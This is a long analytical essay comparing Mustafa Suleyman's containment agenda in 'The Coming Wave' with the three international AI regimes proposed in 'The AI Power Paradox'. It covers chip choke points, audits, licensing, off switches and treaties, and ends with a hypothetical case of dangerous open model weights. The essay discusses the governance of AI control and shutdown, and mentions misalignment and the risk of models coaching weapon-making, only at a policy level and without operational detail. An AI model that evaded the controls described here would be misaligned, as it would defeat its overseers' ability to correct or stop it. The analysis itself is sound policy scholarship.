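# Mustafa Suleyman's containment agenda in "The Coming Wave" and the three AI regimes of "The AI Power Paradox"

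## What does Suleyman mean by containment, and why does he call it both impossible and necessary?

The British AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman uses "containment" to mean society's ability to keep control of a powerful technology, including the ability to shut it down. He made the case for it in "The Coming Wave," a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living organisms). A few weeks earlier he had co-written "The AI Power Paradox," an essay on how governments and technology companies might manage AI together.

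Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and he later became Google's vice president for AI products and policy. He was running the start-up Inflection AI when he wrote "The Coming Wave". He now heads Microsoft AI, where he has used "containment" in a narrower sense. Michael Bhaskar, his co-author on "The Coming Wave", is a writer and publisher who spent two years as writer in residence at DeepMind. Ian Bremmer, his co-author on "The AI Power Paradox", founded the political-risk firm Eurasia Group.

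*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 August 2023 and proposed three overlapping international regimes: one to establish the facts about AI's risks, one to prevent an arms race and one to manage disruption. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) followed on 5 September and proposed ten steps toward containment, from technical safety work to international treaties.

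### What the word covers

Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." The chapter that Rowe (2025) excerpted in *FROM THE PAGE* extends the definition to every stage of development and deployment, and adds that containment sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading.

Containment is a standing capacity to control a technology, not a ban on it, and a society that had this capacity would leave the technology running most of the time. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book's thirteenth chapter, Suleyman (2023) compares containment to a set of guardrails. He warns against picturing it as a magic box that seals the technology away, though he reserves that kind of sealing for rogue malware and pathogens. He does want outright bans on some uses, and named election campaigns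 as one in an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*.

Suleyman considers ordinary regulation necessary but insufficient. Regulators write rules for what they can anticipate, and those rules don't stop determined wrongdoers or laboratory accidents, or remove the financial and military incentives to develop the technology. His example is the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating at the time and which critics said went too far or not far enough. Containment would include such laws along with engineering, corporate incentives, professional culture and diplomacy.

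"Containment" was also the name of the American Cold War policy of limiting Soviet expansion. Suleyman told Axios in September 2023 that he doesn't see technology as a Soviet-style adversary, but he thinks keeping human control of AI will need the same kind of long-range master plan as the Cold War did.

Suleyman uses "containing" a technology to mean both stopping its spread and keeping control of it after it has spread. He offered Axios the safety of modern aircraft as a success for containment, which he credited to an extremely strict licensing regime. This example fits only the second meaning, because aircraft spread everywhere while governments contained their dangers.

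### Why it looks impossible

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin their argument with history. They write that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely, a pattern they call a "seemingly immutable law". Demand lowers costs, which in turn raises demand. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Henry Ford brought out the Model T in 1908, and the world now has some 2 billion combustion engines. Gene sequencing has moved faster, with the cost of reading a human genome falling from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022.

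The spread of technology is half of what "The Coming Wave" calls the containment problem. The other half is that inventors can't foresee what people will do with their inventions. Thomas Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers just wanted music. The refrigerator makers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) didn't intend to damage the ozone layer.

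Suleyman argues that four features of AI and synthetic biology make containment harder. The first is asymmetry, which means that a small actor can do disproportionate damage. In the book's example, Ukrainian volunteers rigged drones with small explosives in 2022, took out vehicles and a supply base, and forced Russian troops to retreat (SuperSummary, *Part 2, Chapters 7-8 Summary*). The second is hyper-evolution, the speed of improvement. OpenAI's first large language model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Bremmer and Suleyman say that GPT-4, five years later, probably had more than a trillion. The third is omni-use. In their example, an AI application that diagnoses diseases might also be able to create one.

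Autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), Suleyman described a test for it in which someone gives an AI system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million in a few months. The system would have to invent a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and sell the result. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that asymmetry and omni-use are features of all technology to some extent, but they regard autonomy as really new.

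The people building these technologies also have strong reasons to carry on. National rivalry is the hardest to overcome, because a government could in theory rein in its own companies and laboratories but not a rival state. Observers quickly called the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, China's "Sputnik moment", and China now has a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. Bremmer and Suleyman think Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology, so both see a pause as unilateral disarmament. Profit is another reason to continue (the book puts Amazon's research budget alone at $78 billion a year), as are curiosity and the scientific habit of publishing whatever one finds. DeepMind learned early that leading researchers chose employers partly by whether they could publish.

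Suleyman and Bhaskar look mainly to the nation-state to do the containing. They describe the state as a bargain in which citizens accept its monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. Cheap cyberattacks, floods of misinformation, job losses and laboratory accidents all make it harder for the state to provide these, so the state gets weaker as the need for containment grows.

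### The dilemma and the narrow path

Suleyman recalls a seminar on technology risks, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, where a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers was falling. These machines print strands of DNA to order, fit on a garage bench and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The professor concluded that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Whether or not the professor was right at the time, Suleyman has this kind of catastrophe in mind when he worries about the unchecked spread of technology.

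The obvious defence is to watch everyone, and Suleyman thinks frightened governments will gradually move towards this. Each accident brings calls for more control. More control weakens the checks on government, which makes it easier to tighten control again, and this eventually leads to a surveillance state.

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that stopping technological development altogether would not be safe either, because technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. They estimate that, with ageing populations and strained resources, productivity would probably have to double or triple just to avoid decline. They admit that some readers might count stagnation as a third pole, which would make the dilemma a trilemma.

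Suleyman arrives at the narrow path by elimination. If openness leads to catastrophe, total control to dystopia and technological stagnation to collapse, the only course left is one with enough control to prevent disaster and enough freedom to preserve progress and democracy. He adds that staying on this path becomes less likely as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

The argument about standstill is the weakest part of this. It shows that giving up technological progress in general would be ruinous, which few people propose, but not that holding back one technology would be. A country could stop training ever larger AI models and go on making solar panels and vaccines. Suleyman and Bhaskar's better objection to moratoriums is that no state or company will give up the advantage a technology gives it unless others do too. But that objection also applies to much of containment, since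 a state that can slow or close down its own AI industry also gives something up if its rivals don't do the same.

### From "must" to "can"

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but it ends with the words "for all our sakes, containment must be possible." When Lily Jamali of Marketplace suggested to Suleyman that he was arguing for containment while also arguing that it was to some extent impossible, he replied, "Yes, exactly."

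The need for containment does not show that it is possible, just as a patient's need for a cure does not show that one exists. But need can make people try harder, and on one reading of the book that is enough. In the thirteenth chapter, Suleyman says that containment is not possible "in our current world", which suggests that the obstacles are present incentives and institutions, and people can change those.

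This reading is coherent, but it requires Suleyman to give up his claim that the spread of technology is an immutable law. If the spread is immutable, no reform will help. If it is a strong tendency that policy sometimes changes, containment comes in degrees and the title of the first chapter is an overstatement. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review, Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book defends the "not possible" thesis. They wonder whether Suleyman, who then offers a plan, is guilty of the "pessimism aversion" he warns others about, which is his term for looking away from conclusions that seem too dark.

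There are reasons to prefer the weaker version of the law. The book's historical sample consists largely of technologies that count as "waves" because they spread around the world, so it is unsurprising that they all spread. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points instead to the many inventions that safety worries, taboos or chance have kept from wide use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Roland's *War and Technology*, a polemic against the idea that military technologies develop inevitably.

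It is unclear how much comfort this offers about AI. One of the examples in the 2023 paper is Europeans not putting ice in their drinks, a choice with no military consequences. AI is more comparable to technologies that promise enormous economic gains. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) looks at England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. The policy did not meaningfully slow the spread. The paper also notes that the record on such technologies is sparse, because there have been so few of them.

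### What the precedents are worth

Suleyman and Bhaskar themselves describe several failed attempts to contain technology. The Ottoman Empire tried to restrict printing. Others resisted the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving, while Tokugawa Japan and the Qianlong emperor of China tried to keep out foreign technology altogether. None of these efforts worked in the long run, according to a paraphrase of the book's argument on the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Technological Containtment* [sic]. In Air University's review *The Coming Wave*, Captain Brad Worley complains that Suleyman undermines his own call to action by telling readers that past attempts failed.

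But "in the long run" is a harsh standard. Japan's seclusion lasted more than two centuries. Anyone who held back a dangerous AI capability for a tenth of that time would have done very well, particularly if others spent those years building defences.

The successes are narrower. Suleyman and Bhaskar call them "glimmers" and list moratoriums on chemical and biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. Suleyman says these were comparatively easy because CFCs had cheaper and safer alternatives, and chemical weapons bring limited advantages and many drawbacks. AI has no obvious substitute and offers a huge advantage to whoever leads. On his checklist of what makes a technology containable, AI does badly on almost every point except its dependence on specialised chips, which he expects to help only in the near term.

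Nuclear weapons are Suleyman's best example of containment. They confer an enormous strategic advantage, yet only a few states have them. Nine did in 2023, though Suleyman wrongly told Marketplace that the number had fallen from 11 to seven. The book credits deliberate non-proliferation policy, helped by how complex and expensive the weapons are. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2019) traces that policy to fear of a world with many nuclear powers, a fear that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970.

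The treaty came after an earlier attempt, the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss the plan. On one reading that she reports, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, the need for control was not enough to produce an agreement in the 1940s, and one came only when the rivals' interests aligned. Bremmer and Suleyman's description of Washington and Beijing gives little sign of that happening with AI.

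The nuclear comparison is weaker on the physical side. AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, and private companies build most of it. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say the comparison looks increasingly outdated, because governments that control the chips needed to train a model can do little about one that already exists, since running it takes far fewer chips.

The aircraft example doesn't support the argument either. Licensing works for planes because even a terrible crash does limited damage, and regulators can learn from it. Bremmer and Suleyman warn that a single malign model could wreak havoc. If one failure is intolerable, it may be impossible to keep control of a technology after it has spread, and then containment in the modest sense requires containment in the ambitious sense. How far this applies to AI depends on how good the defences are, and we can't learn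 that from the historical cases.

### Who has the authority?

Gardels, in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, an essay in Noema magazine, identifies what may be the hardest part of the problem. In open societies, the widely distributed technologies that need to be controlled also erode the legitimacy of any authority that might control them. Earlier societies faced dangerous inventions too, but those inventions did not weaken their ability to respond together.

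Companies further complicate containment. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that outside China a few firms decide what AI models can do and who may use them, and that AI is more likely to weaken state power there than to strengthen it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds a similar theme, a "catastrophic mismatch" between leverage and interest among those who could govern AI, in several recent books on governing technology.

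Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), two US Army reviewers, accept Suleyman's containment problem but not his reliance on the state. In their review, also titled *The Coming Wave*, they point out that no single nation can expect to contain a technology that nearly anyone may end up using. They argue that containment has to be international, which means giving up some of the sovereignty Suleyman wants to strengthen.

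Suleyman himself says, however, that the erosion is uneven. He told Axios that AI will amplify power wherever it already exists, and that autocratic governments will use it to centralise control and step up surveillance, even as it opens new ways to attack them. So some states may well end up with plenty of capacity to contain AI, but by the route he calls dystopia. Democracies stand to lose public consent, which faster computers and bigger police budgets don't supply. Gardels concludes that repairing the institutions through which open societies deliberate has to come before everything else. That work is slow, and Suleyman's case rests on there being little time.

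## What are the ten steps, and could they work?

Suleyman and Bhaskar picture the ten steps as circles that widen from the engineers who build a technology to the public. They don't expect any step to contain AI by itself.

| Step | Who acts | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Engineers and researchers | Makes systems easier to control and switch off |
| 2. Audits | Inspectors with access to the systems | Shows whether the safety measures work |
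| 3. Choke points | Governments with a hold on scarce supplies | Slows development so the other steps can catch up |
| 4. Makers | Critics who go to work on the technology | Puts cautious people where the design decisions happen |
| 5. Businesses | Founders, owners and boards | Weakens the profit motive for racing |
| 6. Government | National governments | Licenses developers and cushions the losers |
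| 7. Alliances | Groups of countries | Brings different countries' rules into line |
| 8. Culture | Scientists and engineers | Spreads the lessons of failures quickly |
| 9. Movements | The public | Puts pressure on everyone above |
| 10. Coherence | All of them | Keeps the steps from undoing one another |

### Technical safety

Suleyman and Bhaskar want "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety". They would also make leading developers spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, and suggest at least 20 per cent. They want this work to produce, among other things, limits on how widely anyone can copy a model, AI systems that help with safety research, and an off switch that can't fail.

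An off switch is the most literal form of containment, but it works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it on their own machines and leave the switch out. The plan therefore depends on keeping the weights of the strongest models secret, which puts Suleyman at odds with companies that publish theirs.

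He defended this position in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin from the week the book came out. Suleyman thought Meta's release of its Llama 2 model had done no material harm, but he objected to publishing future models a hundred to ten thousand times larger. Someone had told him that restricting them was like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands. He called the comparison "absolutely spot on", but still thought people had to discuss restrictions. He is blunter in the book, admitting in a passage quoted on the P2P Foundation wiki that limiting the spread of AI means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders."

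Mitcham and Fuchs object to the Apollo comparison. They borrow a contrast from the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not lift its own people out of poverty. The Moon landing was a hard engineering problem with a clear endpoint. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international AI safety programme would be a "wicked problem", even with the money available.

The objection holds for safety as a whole, since nobody can say what would count as finishing. But parts of the work do look like Apollo. Protecting model weights from theft and building a switch that reliably stops a data centre are both engineering jobs. The objection also gives no reason to spend less. Suleyman told Wiblin that the field needed ten times as many people working on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, even though he expected that danger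 to be about a decade away.

### Audits

An audit in the book's sense needs real access to a system. Inspectors would red-team it, which means attacking it deliberately to find out how it fails, and would track the important training data. Companies that sell access to their models would check who their customers are. Governments would keep a public log of the harm technology causes, from laboratory leaks to cyberattacks, so others could learn from it.

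These measures won't contain the technology unless somebody can act on what the inspectors find. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he would require developers to disclose the size of their latest model. He would also require a common framework covering dangerous abilities, such as coaching a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon.

A model's size is easy to check, but it goes out of date as a warning sign. In the same interview, Suleyman pointed out that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and that three years later developers were getting similar abilities from models with about 2 billion. A size limit written for the 2020 model would have missed these smaller ones. The tests for dangerous abilities are harder to run, but they measure what people are worried about.

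Suleyman had explored using academics as inspectors, but a doctoral student who learns a company's secrets may soon take a job with its competitor. He preferred the consultants whom companies already hire to break into their computer systems, because the consultants' business depends on discretion. But it also depends on being hired again, which may make them reluctant to criticize a client. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that standards written by the industry lack credibility. They want outside auditors who work to credible standards.

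Outside auditing had made some progress by 2026. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out an audit involving Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage of AVERI said it took no compensation for the work. AVERI also refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives. Its answer to Suleyman's worry about leaks is a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment that lets inspectors examine a system without the company handing everything over.

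The law is patchier. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, but legislators in both states dropped audit requirements from their bills. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* defends leaving the details to the companies, arguing that officials would probably write standards that made safety worse. But it doesn't defend trusting companies blindly, and relying on disclosures that no outsider checks comes close to that.

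### Choke points

Only a few companies produce the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. A handful of cloud companies then rent out much of the computing power. A government that can give orders to one of these firms can affect AI developers all over the world. Suleyman and Bhaskar note that China spends more on imported chips than on imported oil.

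They want to use this hold to slow AI. They claim it can delay parts of the technology for a while, but they don't think it can stop AI.

Suleyman also proposed using the chip chokepoint to set terms for buyers rather than to cut them off. He told the *Financial Times* that the US should sell Nvidia chips only to buyers who accept, at a minimum, the voluntary promises that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*). Those promises included testing models before release and investing in cybersecurity. The sales terms would work somewhat like international law, as long as buyers had no other supplier. But someone would still have to check how buyers used the chips after delivery, so the scheme also needs auditors.

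The US had already begun restricting chip sales to China in 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip weakened to fit the rules. Suleyman estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview that this slowed Chinese developers by 30 to 50 per cent, but they could compensate by linking more of the weaker chips together. On his upper estimate, a Chinese laboratory that needed 10,000 H100s for a training run could instead buy 15,000 H800s and end up with the same model at a higher price. He expected the restrictions to matter much more with the next generation of chips, because China would get none of them.

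Suppose a stricter ban delays a dangerous ability by two years. In a passage quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, the book lists things to do with the time, such as adding safety measures, testing the off switch and getting a bill passed. These jobs depend on each other. Researchers have to develop a test that detects the ability, auditors need the right to run it on unreleased models, and a legislature has to give some agency the power to block a model that fails. The agency doesn't know what to block without the test, and if there is no law, a company can release a model even after auditors publish a worrying report. If nobody does any of this work, the ability arrives two years later with the world no better prepared, and the country under the ban has had two years to work on its own chips.

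Another problem with export controls is that they slow China, while the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in American laboratories, which the controls don't restrict. The controls lengthen the US lead, but this creates time for safety only if American companies use some of that lead to slow down. Suleyman's own company, Inflection, had no such plan. When he spoke to Wiblin, it expected to train models a hundred times larger than the best then available within 18 months.

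The controls have had a mixed history since then. The US needed the Dutch government's agreement to keep some of ASML's machines out of China, and negotiated over this from 2022 to 2024, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*. China retaliated in December 2024 with its own controls on materials, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 71*. A choke point is also useful for many things besides safety, and a government can trade it away for any of them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100, which the original rules had kept out, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

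Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports chip controls and transparency laws. He wrote in 2026 that these measures "are not enough" and had felt like all that was possible.

### A treaty and an audit authority

For the alliances step, Suleyman wants "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty", with shared limits on what countries may build. He and Bhaskar also suggest a ban on the riskiest experiments with pathogens and raise the idea of "a World Bank for biotech or a UN for AI".

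Their most concrete idea is an AI Audit Authority, a regulator that would monitor AI development against broadly objective criteria and avoid geopolitical quarrels as far as possible. This is more modest than the treaty. The authority could report that a developer had exceeded a limit, but member governments would have to stop the developer.

The nuclear treaty works partly because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that outsiders could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether it is training new models or running existing ones. The methods include human auditors, records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms in the hardware.

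An authority could plausibly spot a giant training run, but it would have much more trouble with what came afterwards. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) notes that AI may take a large investment at first, but others can then copy or adapt much of it fairly easily. NPR's Steve Inskeep pressed Suleyman on this in an interview carried by KALW (2023), quoting the book's subheading about the "plummeting cost of power". Enriching uranium has stayed difficult for eighty years, whereas training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so inspectors would have to watch more and more places to enforce the same limit.

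Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, found the ten steps generally sensible but rated the chance of a global AI weapons convention as very slim. He suspected that governments would contain only the damage. NUS's more recent *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes a more limited international agency, which would support common testing standards and share information about risks without licensing every model. It could start from the existing network of national AI institutes. This agency resembles the audit authority, but governments seem much more likely to join it.

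### Makers, businesses and the wider public

Suleyman thinks critics should build things. He believes that reports and calls for regulation have little effect, and that people who work on the latest systems learn about their dangers years before outsiders do. But every critic who starts a company adds a competitor to the race. When Wiblin raised this objection about Inflection, Suleyman replied that others would build the models whether he took part or not, and that taking part had got him a seat at the White House, but every developer can make the same argument.

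Suleyman's ideas about businesses come from mostly bad experience. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Google later appointed an outside council of nine members, who had no power to block anything. One member was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Her past remarks about gay and transgender people set off a campaign against the council, which collapsed within about a week. Suleyman had also been trying to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. He told 80,000 Hours that Google's parent company, Alphabet, became reluctant after seeing what happened to the council. When the interviewer asked for a realistic next step, he answered, "Well, I'm really stuck." His later company, Inflection, was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh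 a social purpose against profit. He described such companies to Axios as experiments.

Suleyman's remaining steps are broader. He wants engineers to pause before they build or publish something risky, and to admit failures openly. Popular movements would then demand that companies and governments follow through. He concedes that writers on technology, including him, talk about what "we" should do when no such "we" exists, and he responds, "let's build one."

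### Licensing arrives in the United States

In the government step, Suleyman says the state should hire people who can build technology as well as regulate it, and tax capital and automation to support workers who lose out. It should also license advanced AI, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) includes licensing among the measures that would leave humanity capable, "at the limit, of saying no."

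Britain has invested in the expertise through its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the British approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one.

The US has since gone further than that comparison suggests, without passing a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing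 System" (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

Suleyman's definition of containment includes the power to shut a technology down, and a government did this to two commercial models for nineteen days. It could do so because Anthropic hadn't published the weights. The same order would have achieved very little if copies had been on thousands of private computers. The shutdown also falls short of the licensing in the book, under which developers would know the conditions in advance. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, The Information reported.

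### Do the proposals match the diagnosis?

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They accept that new laws in Europe and America could put the government and alliances steps into practice, but they doubt that European or American leadership is enough to create global rules. They also ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Suleyman gives the plan's hardest jobs to the same weakened, competing states that his book describes. Worley, the Air University reviewer, calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and bureaucracy, though he thinks they are a reasonable place to start a discussion.

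The steps also conflict with each other. Suleyman told Wiblin that the American chip controls were "a declaration of economic war" on China, and an arms-control treaty for AI would need China's signature. Using the choke point therefore makes the alliance harder to get. The coherence step is supposed to deal with such conflicts, but it is only a call for the measures to work in harmony.

The best reply is in the book's thirteenth chapter, where Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the steps as "marginal gains", small efforts that together make good outcomes more likely, and acknowledge that the whole effort might fail. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman made a similar argument about election material. He said a ban by the big companies wouldn't stop people using open models, but it would make the practice a little harder and perhaps a little more taboo.

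This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a step because it won't work perfectly. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, to use an invented figure, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be about 36 per cent. If the ten steps together halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 61 per cent, a large achievement for a set of partial measures. There would still be a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe in those fifty years, and the risk would continue after them, since Suleyman says that the narrow path "must be walked forever".

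## How does the book's agenda differ from the three regimes in Foreign Affairs?

The book's ten steps give nearly everyone something to do, from chip makers to protesters. "The AI Power Paradox" is mostly about institutions. Bremmer and Suleyman propose three international bodies to stop AI from destabilizing the world.

### Governing AI like finance

Bremmer and Suleyman call their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential regulation, in which authorities watch for dangers to the whole financial system instead of only checking that each bank is sound. The Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund do this while trying not to hurt growth. Technoprudential authorities would likewise identify and prevent AI threats to global stability without stifling innovation. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?*, Bremmer described this as governing AI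 much as we govern global finance, without letting everyday politics slow the work.

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. Precaution means preventing harms, since some may be irreversible, and requiring developers to show that their systems are safe. One unusual reason they give for acting early is that AI could weaken some democracies and so make it harder for them to pass rules later.

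Agile rules change as the technology does. In the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), Bremmer and Suleyman warned that a rule could become irrelevant within months. Inclusive governance includes technology companies, along with scientists, trade unions and others with a stake in the outcome. Targeted governance uses voluntary guidance for some risks and strict enforcement for others.

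Impermeability is the most demanding principle. Bremmer and Suleyman think AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because one "breakout" model could do untold damage. They therefore want rules that cover the whole world and every stage of the supply chain, from chip factories to users. By contrast, each country's emissions cuts help the climate even if a neighbour does nothing.

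### The three regimes

Eurasia Group, Bremmer's firm, published a one-page summary of the regimes, *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), which includes some details that the essay lacks.

| Regime | Model | Members | Powers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Independent experts | Publishes assessments and forecasts | Gives governments a shared set of facts |
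| Arms-control arrangement | Cold War arms control | The US, China and their largest technology companies | Monitors and verifies chips and data centres | Restrains the AI race and the spread of dangerous systems |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | The Financial Stability Board | Technocrats, with support from national regulators and standards bodies | Coordinates crisis responses and gets dangerous models taken offline | Prevents crises or stops them spreading |

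The scientific panel would have no power over anyone. Bremmer and Suleyman want it because negotiators can't make good rules while they disagree about what AI is or what harm it might do.

The arms-control arrangement would cover the hardware. A third party would police limits that Washington and Beijing had agreed on. Bremmer and Suleyman rely on self-interest here, because they think both governments have reason to keep powerful systems away from anyone who could threaten the authority of states, including their own.

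Inspecting data centres does little about a model that already exists. The Geotechnology Stability Board would address this gap. It would deal directly with the largest AI companies, much as financial authorities deal with banks whose failure would bring down others. It would also oversee open models, and if someone uploaded an extremely dangerous one, it could take the model down or direct national authorities to do so.

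The Financial Stability Board, the body they copied, can't order a government to do anything. It makes recommendations, and its members decide whether to put them into law. Asking governments to accept a board that could direct them to remove a file would be a much bigger request, and the financial precedent gives little reason to think they would agree.

### What both programmes want

Both programmes include licensing, the use of choke points in the chip supply, and audits by people with direct access to the systems. Both also put the burden of proof on developers.

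No developer can fully meet that burden at present. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and the research behind them. They report that tests can't certify a model as safe, partly because nobody can anticipate every way it might do harm. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well may still be no help to a novice who wants to build a weapon. A strict regulator will therefore block some harmless models. Bremmer and Suleyman ask for proof of safety "above some reasonable threshold", which leaves open how many harmless models they would be willing to block.

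Both programmes also accept some censorship. Bremmer and Suleyman say so in a single sentence about open models. Suleyman and Bhaskar are more candid about how this would look from abroad, conceding in the passage on the P2P Foundation wiki that people will sometimes see it, "perhaps rightly", as American hegemony and Western arrogance. Suleyman isn't always sure where the balance lies, but he is convinced that complete openness would push humanity off the narrow path.

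Open models have organized defenders. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two open letters from summer 2026, one on the importance of models with public weights and one calling for control over the pace of AI development.

### Where they differ

"The Coming Wave" treats AI and synthetic biology as one wave. "The AI Power Paradox" mentions biotechnology only briefly, mainly as one of several fields for which the institutions built for AI could later serve as a model.

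The book also asks more of people outside government. Its steps for engineers, company founders and popular movements have no real counterpart in the essay, which includes civil society in governance but gives it no task of its own. The essay's plan is incomplete as a result, because Bremmer and Suleyman admit that few powerful constituencies favour containing AI and don't explain where the political will for three new regimes would come from. The book at least offers popular movements as a source. By January 2024 Suleyman was calling for both treaties and a mass movement, citing how public demand for green energy had pushed companies to act.

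Suleyman and Bhaskar want stronger states, a position that Gardels contrasts with the libertarianism of Suleyman's Silicon Valley peers. Bremmer and Suleyman start from what they call a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. They would invite these companies to summits and have them sign international agreements alongside governments. The companies wouldn't have the same rights as states, which would keep a final veto.

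A government could both hire its own engineers and negotiate with Google. But the case for letting companies sign treaties rests on the claim that governments "neither understand nor control AI", and that claim looks weaker than it did in 2023. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without needing the company to sign a treaty.

Within three weeks, Suleyman published both a call for an equivalent of the nuclear treaty and a claim that the nuclear comparison was out of date. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bremmer and Suleyman object mainly that finished models are easy to copy, and they still borrow the verification methods of arms control for the chips and data centres used in training. Suleyman has since become more doubtful about the nuclear precedent itself. In his January 2024 article, he wrote that nuclear weapons "have never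 been truly contained", citing the many close calls and nuclear material that disappeared from a US government employee's car in 2017.

The programmes also differ on whether to slow development. Suleyman and Bhaskar want to, and they call the time this would gain "invaluable" in a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote. Bremmer and Suleyman expect Washington and Beijing to reject any pause. They hope the two governments will cooperate on slowing the spread of powerful systems, and they present their regimes as a way to keep the world stable while AI advances. Their precautionary principle would slow development anyway, because developers who have to prove a system is safe will usually release it later.

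### A dangerous model goes online

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, and thousands of people download them on the first day.

Most of the ten steps would have had to work before this happened. An audit might have found the ability, a licence might have forbidden publication, or a more cautious engineering culture might have led someone at the company to object. Once the weights are public, governments are left with censorship. But the book's programme also covers biology. The novice still needs DNA, and governments could require the companies that make it to refuse dangerous orders.

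Under the essay's regimes, the Geotechnology Stability Board would get the website to remove the model, or direct the website's government to force it to. It would also warn national regulators and the cloud companies. By then the US and China might have agreed on safety constraints for open models, such as limits on instructions for biological weapons, although people who have the weights can often train such limits away. Bremmer and Suleyman also suggest that the two countries could cooperate through "interventionist cybertools", a phrase they don't explain. If it means deleting copies from servers in other countries, the owners of those servers might reasonably call it an attack.

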